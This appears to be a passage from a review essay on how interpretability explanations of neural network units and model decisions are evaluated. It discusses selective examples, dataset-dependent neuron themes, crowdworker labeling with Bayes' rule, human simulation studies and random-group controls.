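- One labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activates when a photographer adjusts the exposure of a picture.
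- One labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", stays inactive on the word "coffee" alone but activates on "cup of poison".
- One labelled as being about climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens.

Some labels were also too similar to tell features apart. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, so Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The feature with the matching label was the most active of the five for only two of the five sets of terms. Steering was also unreliable. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, and only a larger one produced tennis.

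Some of these failures come from the label rather than the feature. A feature that responds to "coff" is easy to interpret once it is described correctly, and suppressing it has the effect one would expect from that description. Ronge and colleagues still count it against the method, because they aimed to find features for human concepts, not strings of letters. It is harder to think of a description that would fit the climate change feature.

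The failures are hand-picked too. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose examples to warn against hasty generalization. A few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that people can trust a feature's label without checking it, a claim that matters to anyone who wants to use the feature as a safety control. But neither the demonstrations nor the counterexamples show whether 5% or 95% of the roughly one million labels are right.

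### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

If a paper doesn't explain how its authors chose their examples, an outsider may struggle to find out. Some evidence for this comes from research on a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would have reversed a particular prediction.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary lender who rejects a woman's loan application. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, or that she would have got it if she had identified as male. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few things as possible, which favours the second explanation, but gives her the first.

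Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's real procedure, which includes the models, the methods that generate explanations, and the rule for ranking them. They simulated a provider who secretly avoids explanations that involve sex, relationship or marital status, and an auditor who has the provider's code and random seeds.

Whether the auditor could catch the provider depended on the ranking rule the provider claimed to use. If the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original input, the auditor could see that closer ones had been available. If the claimed rule was fewest changes, the auditor saw nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because many explanations tied for first place. Eight of the first 100 cases revealed the selection. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss it 43%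 of the time (0.92¹⁰).

Rerunning the code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the published explanation, but not whether the provider tried other procedures and withheld the results.

These findings do not transfer directly to units. A layer has a fixed list of units, whereas the set of possible counterfactual explanations is enormous and changes with the random seed, so it should be easier to sample units fairly and to check the sampling. But interpretability researchers have similar freedom in choosing the layer, the autoencoder, the dataset and the number of inputs to show, and many combinations are defensible. Someone who reruns the code for ten published features and gets the same ten panels learns nothing about the features left out of the paper.

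### One neuron with three themes

Even if researchers pick units at random, the inputs they show may not represent those units fairly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on which text collection researchers search.

They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of 768 neurons in the final layer of BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They could then list, for any neuron, the sentences from each source that activated it most strongly.

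Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each set of texts. Its top sentences from the Quora questions asked what a song means, such as one by Johnny Cash or Tears for Fears. Those from the Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a football stadium in 2006. In those from the novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have named the neuron with confidence, but the name would have depended on the list.

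To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any property shared by at least three sentences in a set. Each set contained a neuron's top ten sentences from one source, the top ten for a random direction in the layer's activations, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

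| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences that fit a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

Annotators seldom agreed that random sentences had a pattern, so the patterns were not just imagined. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns changed with the source of the sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources, whereas a neuron with one stable theme would have had one.

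These samples are small. The counts for the four sources add up to 25 neuron sets, so the average of 2.5 probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in three of six neuron sets. The main experiment also covered only one layer, but an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error, but mostly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from its activations. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together.

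Each source is like an island where people with the same trade live near one another. The ten easternmost houses may all belong to fishermen on one island and to potters on the next. Each list of ten has a clear theme, but "east" does not mean fishing or pottery. Any other compass direction would give themed lists too, which is why random directions also produced patterns.

For some neurons, the true theme may be the one in whichever source activates the neuron most strongly. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of sources, the activations of the two top-ten lists overlapped 38% of the time, and in those cases neither list is clearly the better guide.

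Some themes did hold in more than one source. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more common or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one source, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. About 6% of pairs moved in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% if the two sources had been unrelated. The paper calls a theme that holds everywhere "global" and one that holds only within a source "dataset-level". Readers cannot tell the two apart from a list of top sentences from one source.

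Later papers have responded to this result without repeating the annotation experiment. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarizes it as showing that a neuron's concepts are "entirely unrelated" across datasets, a stronger claim than the evidence about shared words supports. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that make a particular next word more likely, and argues that they are less prone to the illusion because they promote the same word in any context. Its prompts came from the Pile, a mixture of many text datasets, and each set of top prompts drew on at least two of those datasets. This precaution is sensible, though two is a small minimum. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

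### What the top ten images leave out

The strongest inputs can be misleading even within one dataset. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active on 500 of 10,000 photographs. It responds to tall, narrow structures such as chimneys, church towers and wind turbines, but the ten photographs that activate it most strongly all show lighthouses. The table compares three descriptions of this unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, the correlation treats the unit as either on or off.

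| Description | Top ten photographs that fit | All active photographs that fit | Fitting photographs that activate the unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses | 10 of 10 | 40 of 500 | 40 of 50 | 0.24 |
| Tall, narrow structures | 10 of 10 | 450 of 500 | 450 of 600 | 0.81 |
| Outdoor scenes | 10 of 10 | 500 of 500 | 500 of 5,000 | 0.23 |

A rater who checks each description against the top ten photographs will accept all three, because that test measures only recall. "Lighthouses" misses 92% of the photographs that activate the unit. "Outdoor scenes" misses none, but nine out of ten outdoor scenes don't activate the unit. Both descriptions correlate weakly with activation, because the correlation falls when a description is too narrow or too broad.

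Real units probably have this problem too, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did much worse at matching images that were only slightly less extreme. Whether it matters depends on how someone will use the description. An engineer who wants an alarm for very strong activations may need only a description of the inputs that cause them. A paper that reports such a description should say that it covers only the top of the activation range.

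### Estimating the correlation with crowdworkers

*Beyond Top Activations*, the published version of Oikarinen and colleagues' 2025 study of crowdworkers, estimates the correlation over a whole dataset. Its raters read a description, such as "ground beetle", and tick which of 15 photographs contain it. The researchers then compare the ticks with the neuron's activations, which the raters have not seen:

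correlation = average over all photographs of (standardized activation × standardized label)

The label is 1 if the photograph contains the concept and 0 otherwise. The researchers standardize a number by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

Labeling all 50,000 photographs in the dataset would be expensive. At six cents per rater for every fifteen photographs, using three raters would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. A random sample would be cheaper but inefficient. If 1% of photographs contain the concept, a sample of 180 will include about two of them.

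Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling: they draw the most informative photographs more often and correct for this afterwards. A photograph affects the average most when its activation and its label are both far from their usual values. The activation is known, and SigLIP, an image-and-caption network, estimates the label. The method draws most photographs with probability proportional to the product of the two, and the rest purely at random. If it draws a photograph ten times as often as purely random sampling would, that photograph counts a tenth as much in the average.

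With this correction, the estimate is not biased towards the photographs that SigLIP scores highly. It reached the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many photographs. The gain was smallest for unfamiliar concepts, for which human judgment would be most useful. For concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, the average error with 180 photographs fell from 68% of the correlation to 9%, but for concepts that it could barely recognize, the error stayed at about 27%.

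### Why one "yes" is weak evidence

Raters also make mistakes, and even a modest error rate can overwhelm a rare concept. The 2025 version of the study estimated that 13% of crowdworkers' answers were wrong. Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 with a lizard:

- One rater looks at every photograph. The rater says yes to 87 of the 100 photographs with a lizard and, by mistake, to 1,287 of the 9,900 without one.
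- Of the 1,374 photographs with a "yes", only 87 show a lizard, so one "yes" is right about 6% of the time.
- Three raters look at every photograph and make independent mistakes. All three say yes to about 66 photographs with a lizard (100 × 0.87³) and 22 without one (9,900 × 0.13³).
- Three "yes" answers are therefore right about 75% of the time.

The published version raises the estimated error rate to about 23%, which makes a large difference:

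| Wrong answers | One "yes" is right | Three "yes" answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6% of the time | 75% of the time |
| 23% | 3% of the time | 27% of the time |

At the higher rate, a photograph that three out of three raters say contains a lizard probably doesn't. A majority vote would count it as a lizard anyway, because majority voting ignores how rare lizards are. Oikarinen and colleagues instead combine the answers with Bayes' rule, which takes rarity into account:

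P(concept given the answers) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the probability that a photograph contains the concept, multiplied by the probability that raters would then give these answers. *B* is the same product for a photograph without the concept. The researchers use the resulting probability as the label instead of a plain yes or no.

The calculation needs a starting probability. One version of the method uses 5% for every photograph, and the other uses SigLIP's estimate for each one. If SigLIP's estimate for a lizard is 50%, a single "yes" raises the probability to 77% when 23% of answers are wrong. Using Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed to about a third.

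The calculation also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If a photograph shows a salamander, all three raters may mistake it for a lizard, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version that allows some photographs to be harder than others, but it worked slightly worse.

More careful raters would help. On a test set with known labels, crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77. In the main study, crowdworkers' kappa was 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. Part of the reason is that some descriptions, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", don't name anything raters could reliably identify in a photograph.

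### What the study cost and which descriptions did best

The 2025 version estimated that evaluating 1,000 descriptions would cost $108,000 with the standard approach and $720 with the new one, using two raters for each of 90 photographs. The published version used three raters for each of 180 photographs and estimated the costs at about $90,000 and $2,160, so the estimated saving fell from 150-fold to about 40-fold.

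The 1,000 descriptions came from five automatic methods, each applied to 100 random neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. The table gives the published correlations, averaged over the two networks, for both ways of setting the starting probability.

| Method | Starting probability from SigLIP | Same starting probability for every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
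| CLIP-Dissect | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Linear Explanations came first in both columns. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD rely on language models and can write detailed descriptions, but they focus on the strongest inputs, so their descriptions are often too specific. Both methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, whose strongest inputs are probably more typical of the rest.

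Linear Explanations' first place is more certain than the size of its lead. The winning version uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities in the first column. Without those probabilities, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). The ranking of the lower-placed methods also differs between columns.

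The average correlations are all low. A correlation of 0.21 means the description accounts for about 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation, although labeling errors also lower the figure. Individual neurons differ widely. One neuron in the vision transformer seems to activate only on ibex and mountain goats, and its best description had a correlation above 0.5. A neuron in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single short description could fit it well.

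This is much better evidence for claim 3, that a theme describes the unit over all inputs, than approval of the top ten images is. But "all inputs" here means 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Bolukbasi and colleagues' result is a reason to repeat the test on other collections, since "mountain goats" might describe the neuron well on ImageNet but badly on paintings or satellite images.

### Safeguards

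The simplest protection against selective examples is to draw units at random from a stated list. Researchers should fix the random seed before they look at any units, so that they can't try several seeds and publish the sample they like best. Hinns and colleagues recommend the same for counterfactual explanations. Researchers should also report any units they removed before sampling, such as those that never activate. The sample need not be huge. If 50 random features all match their labels, the share of bad labels in the whole layer is probably below 6%, because a higher share would produce a sample with no bad labels less than 5% of the time.

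Inputs should come from the whole activation range and include some that leave the unit inactive. Automated pipelines already do this with little effort. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tests explanations of language model features on texts from each tenth of the activation distribution and on twenty random texts that do not activate the feature. The pipeline in *Automating interpretability with agents* also samples across the range, and searches for contrasting texts that leave the feature inactive. Contrasting texts are useful because random inactive ones are often easy to reject. For the lighthouse unit, a photograph of a wide, low building by the sea would be a harder test than a photograph of a bowl of soup.

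Sampling evenly across the activation range overrepresents strong activations, which are rare. A description that fits nine out of ten sampled inputs may therefore fit far fewer of the inputs that the unit normally responds to. Researchers can correct for this with weights, as *Beyond Top Activations* does, or report a separate score for each activation band.

Researchers should also report their failures, with totals. They could write, for example, "We drew 50 features at random. Raters agreed on a theme for 31, disagreed about 11 and found no theme in 8." Showing a few of the worst cases in the same format as the best would help readers see what a failure looks like. Researchers can still print their most striking examples if they state in the caption that they picked them by hand, and from how many.

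## Whether liked explanations help people predict a model

People may like an explanation because it is short, familiar or confidently worded. If their ratings also reflect understanding, explanations they rate highly should help them predict a model better. Researchers have tested how well people predict the behavior of single units and the decisions of whole models.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

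A rater can pass a matching test by thinking that a unit responds to bicycles when it actually responds to spokes. The 2021 experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* used a task that can distinguish between such explanations. The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a channel in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They placed a grey or coloured square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants picked the copy they thought activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

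The study involved 323 crowdworkers and 18 channels that Borowski and colleagues had used in their first matching experiment. Participants saw either nine reference images of one kind or none. They were right about 67% of the time with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference, including ordinary photographs, and 60% with no references. If participants would otherwise have been right 60% of the time, they got the answer from the references in only about one trial in six. Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

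Feature visualizations contain only what raised the activation, so they should have been more useful than photographs in this task, but they weren't. Two simple rules that ignore the references also scored 63%. One picks the copy in which the main object is more visible, and the other picks the copy whose square hides the plainer region.

Agreement between participants was fairly low. Of the rules that the researchers could compare with participants' choices, the closest match was the one that keeps the most eye-catching region visible, as judged by a program that predicts where people look. This rule was less accurate than the other two, so participants were probably guided partly by what caught their eye. The researchers suggest instead that the network has learned to respond to the same regions that people notice, and both explanations could be true.

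Participants who saw feature visualizations agreed with one another relatively little, perhaps because such pictures are unfamiliar. But they were as accurate as participants who saw photographs, so their lower agreement does not suggest that they understood the channels less well. The squares had sides 40% as long as the image's and could hide a dog's eyes and snout together. This limits how well the test can distinguish two themes.

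### Ratings compared with accuracy

Most studies that compare ratings with performance use explanations of a whole model's decisions rather than interpretations of individual units. For example, an explanation might list the words that led a classifier to call a film review positive. These studies can show how well people judge their own understanding of a model, but not whether unit labels are accurate.

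Researchers usually measure understanding with a simulation test, in which people predict a model's output. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's output for one input and then predict its output for an edited version of that input.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave both tests to 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Students made predictions before and after they saw explanations, so the change in accuracy measured what the explanations added. Half of the models' answers were wrong, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer every time. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's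 output.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the most influential words or variables with their weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always keeps its answer. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows step-by-step edits that reverse the answer. The fifth method, the composite, combines these four.

| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income |
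|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 points | 5.36 | +11.3 points |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain in accuracy on the income data was statistically significant. The composite had the second-highest rating on that data but hardly changed accuracy. The margins of error are around 10 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

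Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted better on the items whose explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The range for income was similar. These results give no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but Hase and Bansal point out that they do not rule it out. A gain of five points per rating step, which is near the top of the film-review range, would make ratings quite useful.

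Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. When volunteers could read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but the sample is too small to conclude much from a two-point gain. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

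A research review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In a comparison of explanation methods, perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with task accuracy.

### Preferences that change with the task

Even a clear preference for one kind of explanation may depend on what people are doing when they state it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a given fat content. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and the analysis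 covered 102 people, 65 of whom saw explanations.

Most people who predicted the AI's decision preferred the similar meals (62%), but they were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation. Most people who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredient lists (63%), yet when the AI's advice was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

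Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people had to study the explanations in the prediction task but could skim them when making their own decisions. In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had. People rating coherence also have to give the explanation their full attention. An engineer trying to fix a classifier may look at the same nine photographs for two seconds and form a different impression.

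### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can use explanations to tell when an image classifier is wrong. Its 19 studies, with 50 crowdworkers each, compared four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the regions that support an answer. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to stored image patches. Most studies used photographs of birds, and participants usually did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

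In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 66% to 76% of the correct bird predictions, depending on the explanation method, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. With GradCAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

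Participants also rated how similar the matched image parts looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. This matters for coherence ratings because it shows that people and a network can agree very little about which image parts are alike. The test itself may explain some of the gap. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the study hid the activation values that such models use.

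Participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task. Once they learned their scores, the average fell to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

### Knowing where to look

Explanations sometimes help people predict a model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained 1,150 crowdworkers to predict an image classifier's answers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with more images. Some saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a heatmap could not give away the answer. A control group studied heatmaps that were made without the classifier and showed whatever stands out to the eye.

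The value of the heatmaps depended on the problem:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow. In the last test, people who had studied GradCAM heatmaps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps and 61% for the control group.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Three of the six heatmap methods helped significantly. One of them, SmoothGrad, raised accuracy in the last test from 79% to 86%.
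- **Red foxes and kit foxes.** None of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues then checked whether the most faithful heatmaps were the most useful. They measured faithfulness by removing the pixels a heatmap marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Heatmaps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful.

The researchers think the problem is that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features of that part. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ears, a person still has to work out whether their width, shape or colour matters. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which fits this idea. Pictures of a unit can be ambiguous in the same way.

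### Language models as the readers

Newer studies often ask a language model, instead of a person, to read the explanation and predict the output. The results vary with the reader and the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five language models as readers. Explanations from two models did not help any of the readers before those two models were trained further. After the training, their explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. These explanations improved the weaker readers' predictions and worsened the stronger readers', perhaps because the stronger readers already predicted well enough for wrong explanations to lower their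 accuracy.

A language model may also be a poor substitute for a person in these tests. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. On a larger set of questions, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with the two-point gain for people.

### How much an explanation could help

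A small gain in accuracy may mean that the explanation was poor, that people used it badly, or that there was little left to learn. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo et al., 2025) separates these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how the evidence relates to the right answer and always makes the best choice.

Suppose auditors must decide whether a language model's training data contained toxic comments, and half of the models they see had such data. Guessing is right 50% of the time. An ideal reasoner who sees the model's inputs and outputs is right 80% of the time. Human auditors are right 65% of the time without an explanation and 68% with one. Guo and colleagues would calculate three values:

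- The theoretic value is 80 − 50, or 30 points. It is the most that anyone could gain from the evidence.
- The human-complementary value is 80 − 65, or 15 points. It is the part of that gain that people's own judgments do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is 68 − 65, or 3 points. It is what the explanation actually added, and measuring it requires an experiment with people.

The explanation therefore produced a fifth of the possible improvement. If the ideal reasoner had scored only 66%, no explanation of the same evidence could have helped much, and the researchers could have learned this before recruiting participants.

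Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and output cannot help an ideal reasoner, who could already have worked out everything in it. Such explanations help people because people don't work out everything that the input and output imply. However, an account of a model's internal activations can contain new information if two models could produce the same output through different internal computations.

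They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 points, while heatmaps of random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were marked. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations barely changed their accuracy, and the analysis showed that most of the explanations contained little information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect.

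Guo and colleagues also ran an audit with sparse autoencoder features. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human. It saw a text, one model's continuation of it, and descriptions of up to five features, then judged which model had written the continuation. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. The features' theoretical value stopped growing at three, so Qwen3-14B was not yet using all the information it had at that point.

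No person took part in this audit, so it does not show how much the descriptions would help a human auditor. The theoretic value also does not measure whether the descriptions are accurate. An ideal reasoner already knows how often each feature appears with each model, so a feature that responds to insults would, in principle, be just as valuable to that reasoner if it were mislabeled "coffee".

### Good explanations, bad predictions and the reverse

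Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how accurate an explanation was. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI classified a curve by whether a particular stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. The explanation was a heatmap, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area on that stretch. Each person saw only one level of accuracy, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

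| Highlighted area in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. More accurate heatmaps clearly helped, although the difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. But even with perfect heatmaps, many people did little better than guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule afterwards. Poor predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, since people may fail to use a perfectly accurate one.

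People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy in predicting the model only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This limits how useful ratings are in practice, because researchers want to use them to judge whether an explanation is good. In this experiment, they would have needed to know that an explanation was correct before relying on its ratings.

Some participants made the opposite mistake. They predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern. This can easily happen with real models too. Suppose a classifier labels an animal a husky whenever the lower half of the photograph is bright, and people are given the explanation that it detects snow. Snow is nearly always bright, so people who believe the explanation will predict most of the classifier's answers correctly. They will be wrong about a wolf on white sand or a husky in snow at dusk, and a simulation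 test will reveal the error only if it includes such photographs.

Even if people perfectly predicted the classifier's answers on those photographs, that would only show that they know how its answers depend on brightness. Two networks can give the same answers but compute brightness with different units, so testing whether people can predict a whole model's answers cannot show whether the label on any one unit is right.

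## Controls: untrained networks, random clusters and activation paths

A high coherence rating is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters see a theme in something meaningless. Researchers can measure this by repeating the whole procedure on a control that lacks the learned mechanism, such as an untrained network or a random group of neurons, and counting how often the result still looks meaningful.

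Suppose a researcher sorts the neurons of an image classifier into 100 clusters and makes pictures for each one, and raters call 70 of the clusters coherent. The researcher then makes pictures in the same way for 100 random groups of neurons, matched to the clusters in size and layer. Raters, who don't know which groups are random, call 62 of these coherent.

Most of the 70 clusters would probably have looked coherent however the researcher had grouped the neurons, since raters also called 62% of the random groups coherent. Perhaps the raters were generous, or perhaps any few neurons from the same layer respond to similar things. The clustering added only 8 points, about a fifth of the possible improvement over random groups. Even this difference may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to +21 points. With 1,000 groups of each kind and the same percentages, the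 interval would run from about 4 to 12 points, which would indicate a real but small effect. If raters had called only 12 of the random groups coherent, the same 70 clusters would be strong evidence that the clustering groups related neurons.

What a control can show depends on what it leaves out:

| Control | What it lacks | What a clear gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of neurons in a trained network | The clustering | Neurons in a cluster have more in common than other neurons in the layer |
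| Random directions in a trained network | The choice of direction | The chosen units have clearer themes than other directions |
| An untrained network | Everything learned in training | Training produced the themes |
| An autoencoder with random parts | Some of what the autoencoder learned | The learned parts matter |

Researchers have used random directions as a control since at least 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that the images that most strongly activated a random direction looked as closely related as those for a single neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators later found patterns about equally often for neurons and for random directions in BERT. Both results count against the idea that single neurons have clearer themes than other directions. They don't suggest that the networks had learned nothing, because the random directions were in trained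 networks.

### Random groups of neurons

The main study of neuron clusters used a control much like the one in the invented example, but without raters. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether groups of neurons in ordinary image classifiers specialize in parts of the task. Asking people about every group would have been hard to do at scale, so they used automatic measurements:

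1. They treated the network as a graph, with one point for each neuron or channel. In one version, the link between two neurons was as strong as the weight between them. In the other, it depended on how closely their activations were related across many images.
2. They divided the graph with spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Small networks got 16 clusters and ImageNet classifiers got 32.
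3. They split clusters that spanned several layers, so that each group lay within one layer.
4. They scored each group and compared it with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

The researchers measured a group's importance by how much accuracy the classifier lost when they disconnected the group. To measure coherence, they optimized a single image to drive all the group's neurons at once and recorded the total activation. If one image can do this, the neurons probably respond to related things. Strongly negative activations also counted towards the total, so the image might excite some of the neurons and suppress others. The researchers also measured coherence by whether disconnecting the group lowered accuracy much more for some classes than for others.

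The table shows how the typical cluster compared with random groups. A value of 1 means they scored the same, and 1.05 means the cluster scored roughly 10% higher. The ranges cover four ways of clustering each network.

| Network and images | Accuracy lost | Activation from one image | Difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.88–1.12 | 1.00–1.03 | 0.65–0.70 |
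| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.81–1.08 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.53–0.64 |
| VGG, small photographs | 0.68–0.96 | 0.87–1.38 | 0.41–0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.79–0.88 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not measured | 1.05–1.10 | not measured |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.98 | not measured | 0.96–0.98 |

In VGG-16, disconnecting a typical cluster did more damage than disconnecting a random group. In ResNet18 it did slightly less, but an unusually large number of clusters ranked near the top for damage when compared with random groups. This can happen if, for example, three clusters in ten do more damage than all 19 of their random groups and the other seven do very little. The average is then low, but chance would put only one cluster in twenty at the top. Hod and colleagues count the ResNet18 result as a success because they want to find the few groups worth studying.

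Clusters usually did better than random groups on the activation measure, but the advantage was mostly small. It was roughly 9% to 22% in the two ImageNet classifiers that had this test. The largest advantage, about double, came from clustering the VGG for small photographs by its activations. That result partly follows from the clustering method, because neurons whose activations rise together are easier to activate with one image. But in the ImageNet classifiers, clusters based only on weights did about as well as those based on activations, so the method cannot fully explain the advantage.

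The last column shows that disconnecting a typical cluster affected the classes more evenly than disconnecting a random group did. These results give little reason to think that a cluster serves a particular class, even if a rater might see dogs in its picture and call it the "dog cluster". Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss specialization that people could understand and do not identify what a group does. The study therefore can't show how many clusters people would have found coherent.

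### Untrained language models

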